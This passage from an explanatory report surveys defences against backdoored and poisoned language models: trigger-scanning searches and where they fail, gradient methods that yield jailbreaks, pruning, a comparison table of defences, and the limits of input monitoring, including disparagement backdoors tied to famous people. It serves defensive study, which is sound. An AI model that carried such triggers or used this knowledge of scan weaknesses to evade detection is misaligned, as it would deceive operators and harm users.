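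Their most successful scan is a simple search that inserts each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into some 150 prompts and ranks them by how often the unwanted behaviour appears. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Three gradient-based methods never found it and instead produced general-purpose jailbreaks, which would also work on models without a backdoor.

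Hughes and colleagues conclude that the search finds the trigger wherever the backdoor works well, but their test was easier than a real scan. The list of candidates already contained the trigger, and the search inserted each candidate at the position used in training. A real defender wouldn't know whether the list contained the trigger or where to insert it. One scan also requires about 3.6 million answers from the model, and if the trigger consisted of two tokens from the same list, there would be 576 million pairs to try.

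In one safety classifier with 4 billion parameters, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens also produced the wrong label, so the ranking showed almost nothing. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th, behind hundreds of accidental jailbreaks. To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the unwanted behaviour depends on the input and the weights together. Real triggers usually reduced this measure much more than jailbreaks did. The results use a cut-off of 0.80, but the description of the method gives 0.70, so a defender would want to see one fixed value tested on new models.

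Backdoors are easier to find when they also activate on inputs similar to their trigger. In a model with a trigger about Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama activated the backdoor in up to 97% of cases, though nobody had planted them as triggers. A defender could have discovered this backdoor by trying only the names of well-known politicians.

Hughes and colleagues also suggest watching for unusual scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Backdoors changed these scores by up to 10 percentage points compared with a clean model whose training was otherwise identical, but the defender the paper describes doesn't have such a model.

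A defender who finds a backdoor may not be able to remove it, and will usually have to reject the model. Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which deletes parts of the network in the hope of destroying the backdoor before the model's useful abilities. Removing half the attention heads cut the success rate of the backdoors against refusals from about 21% to 10%, but the models kept only about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Removing 90% of the network made the backdoors for negative writing work more often, in 61% to 81% of cases, and reduced the knowledge scores to the level of guessing.

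### Comparing the defences

| Defence | When it applies | What the defender needs | Cost | What it can detect | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance checks | Before training | Records of sources | Storage and staff time | Altered files, untrusted suppliers | Bad sources can be dropped |
| Outlier filter | Before training | The training data | 0.3% of training in the example above | Examples that look odd | The model never learns from them |
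| Activation clustering, spectral signatures | After a first training run | The training data, usually with labels | A second training run | Examples that the network represents differently | Retraining removes their effect |
| Adversarial training | During training | Control of the training | About 11 times as much with a ten-step search | Nothing | Small changes to inputs do less damage |
| Model scan | Before use | The finished model | From milliseconds to days | Backdoors like those the scan was built for | Little, except by rejecting the model |
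| Input baseline, trigger tests | During use | Live inputs and a reference set | Some computation for every input | Unusual inputs, some triggers | One input at a time can be blocked |

The methods in the first three rows of the table remove the cause, which monitoring cannot do. If a filter discards the 250 poisoned documents, the trigger has no effect on any copy of the model. A monitor that catches 90% of triggered inputs still lets 100 of every 1,000 through, and the operator has to keep it running for as long as the model is in use.

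Input monitoring also doesn't help when poison causes wrong answers to ordinary inputs. In the ToxScreen models that disparage a famous person, the trigger is a question about that person. The backdoors worked in 55% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Many users ask about famous people, so comparing inputs with a baseline would not flag these questions. The operator would have to examine the answers and notice that they are much harsher than answers about comparable people.

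A company that downloads a coding agent has no training data to filter, but it can still check what the agent reads and does. Monitoring can also let defenders respond to attacks that nobody knew about during training, such as a new way of altering images or a hostile document that someone later adds to a collection.

A run-time alarm can make repair possible even after deployment. If a monitor flags an input that contains the trigger, a developer who kept the training data can search it for the same string. A text search would find all 250 of the poisoned documents of October 2025. The developer could then use the provenance records to look for other pages from the same sites, remove those pages along with the poisoned documents, and retrain. A customer with only the model file would have to block the trigger or switch to another model.
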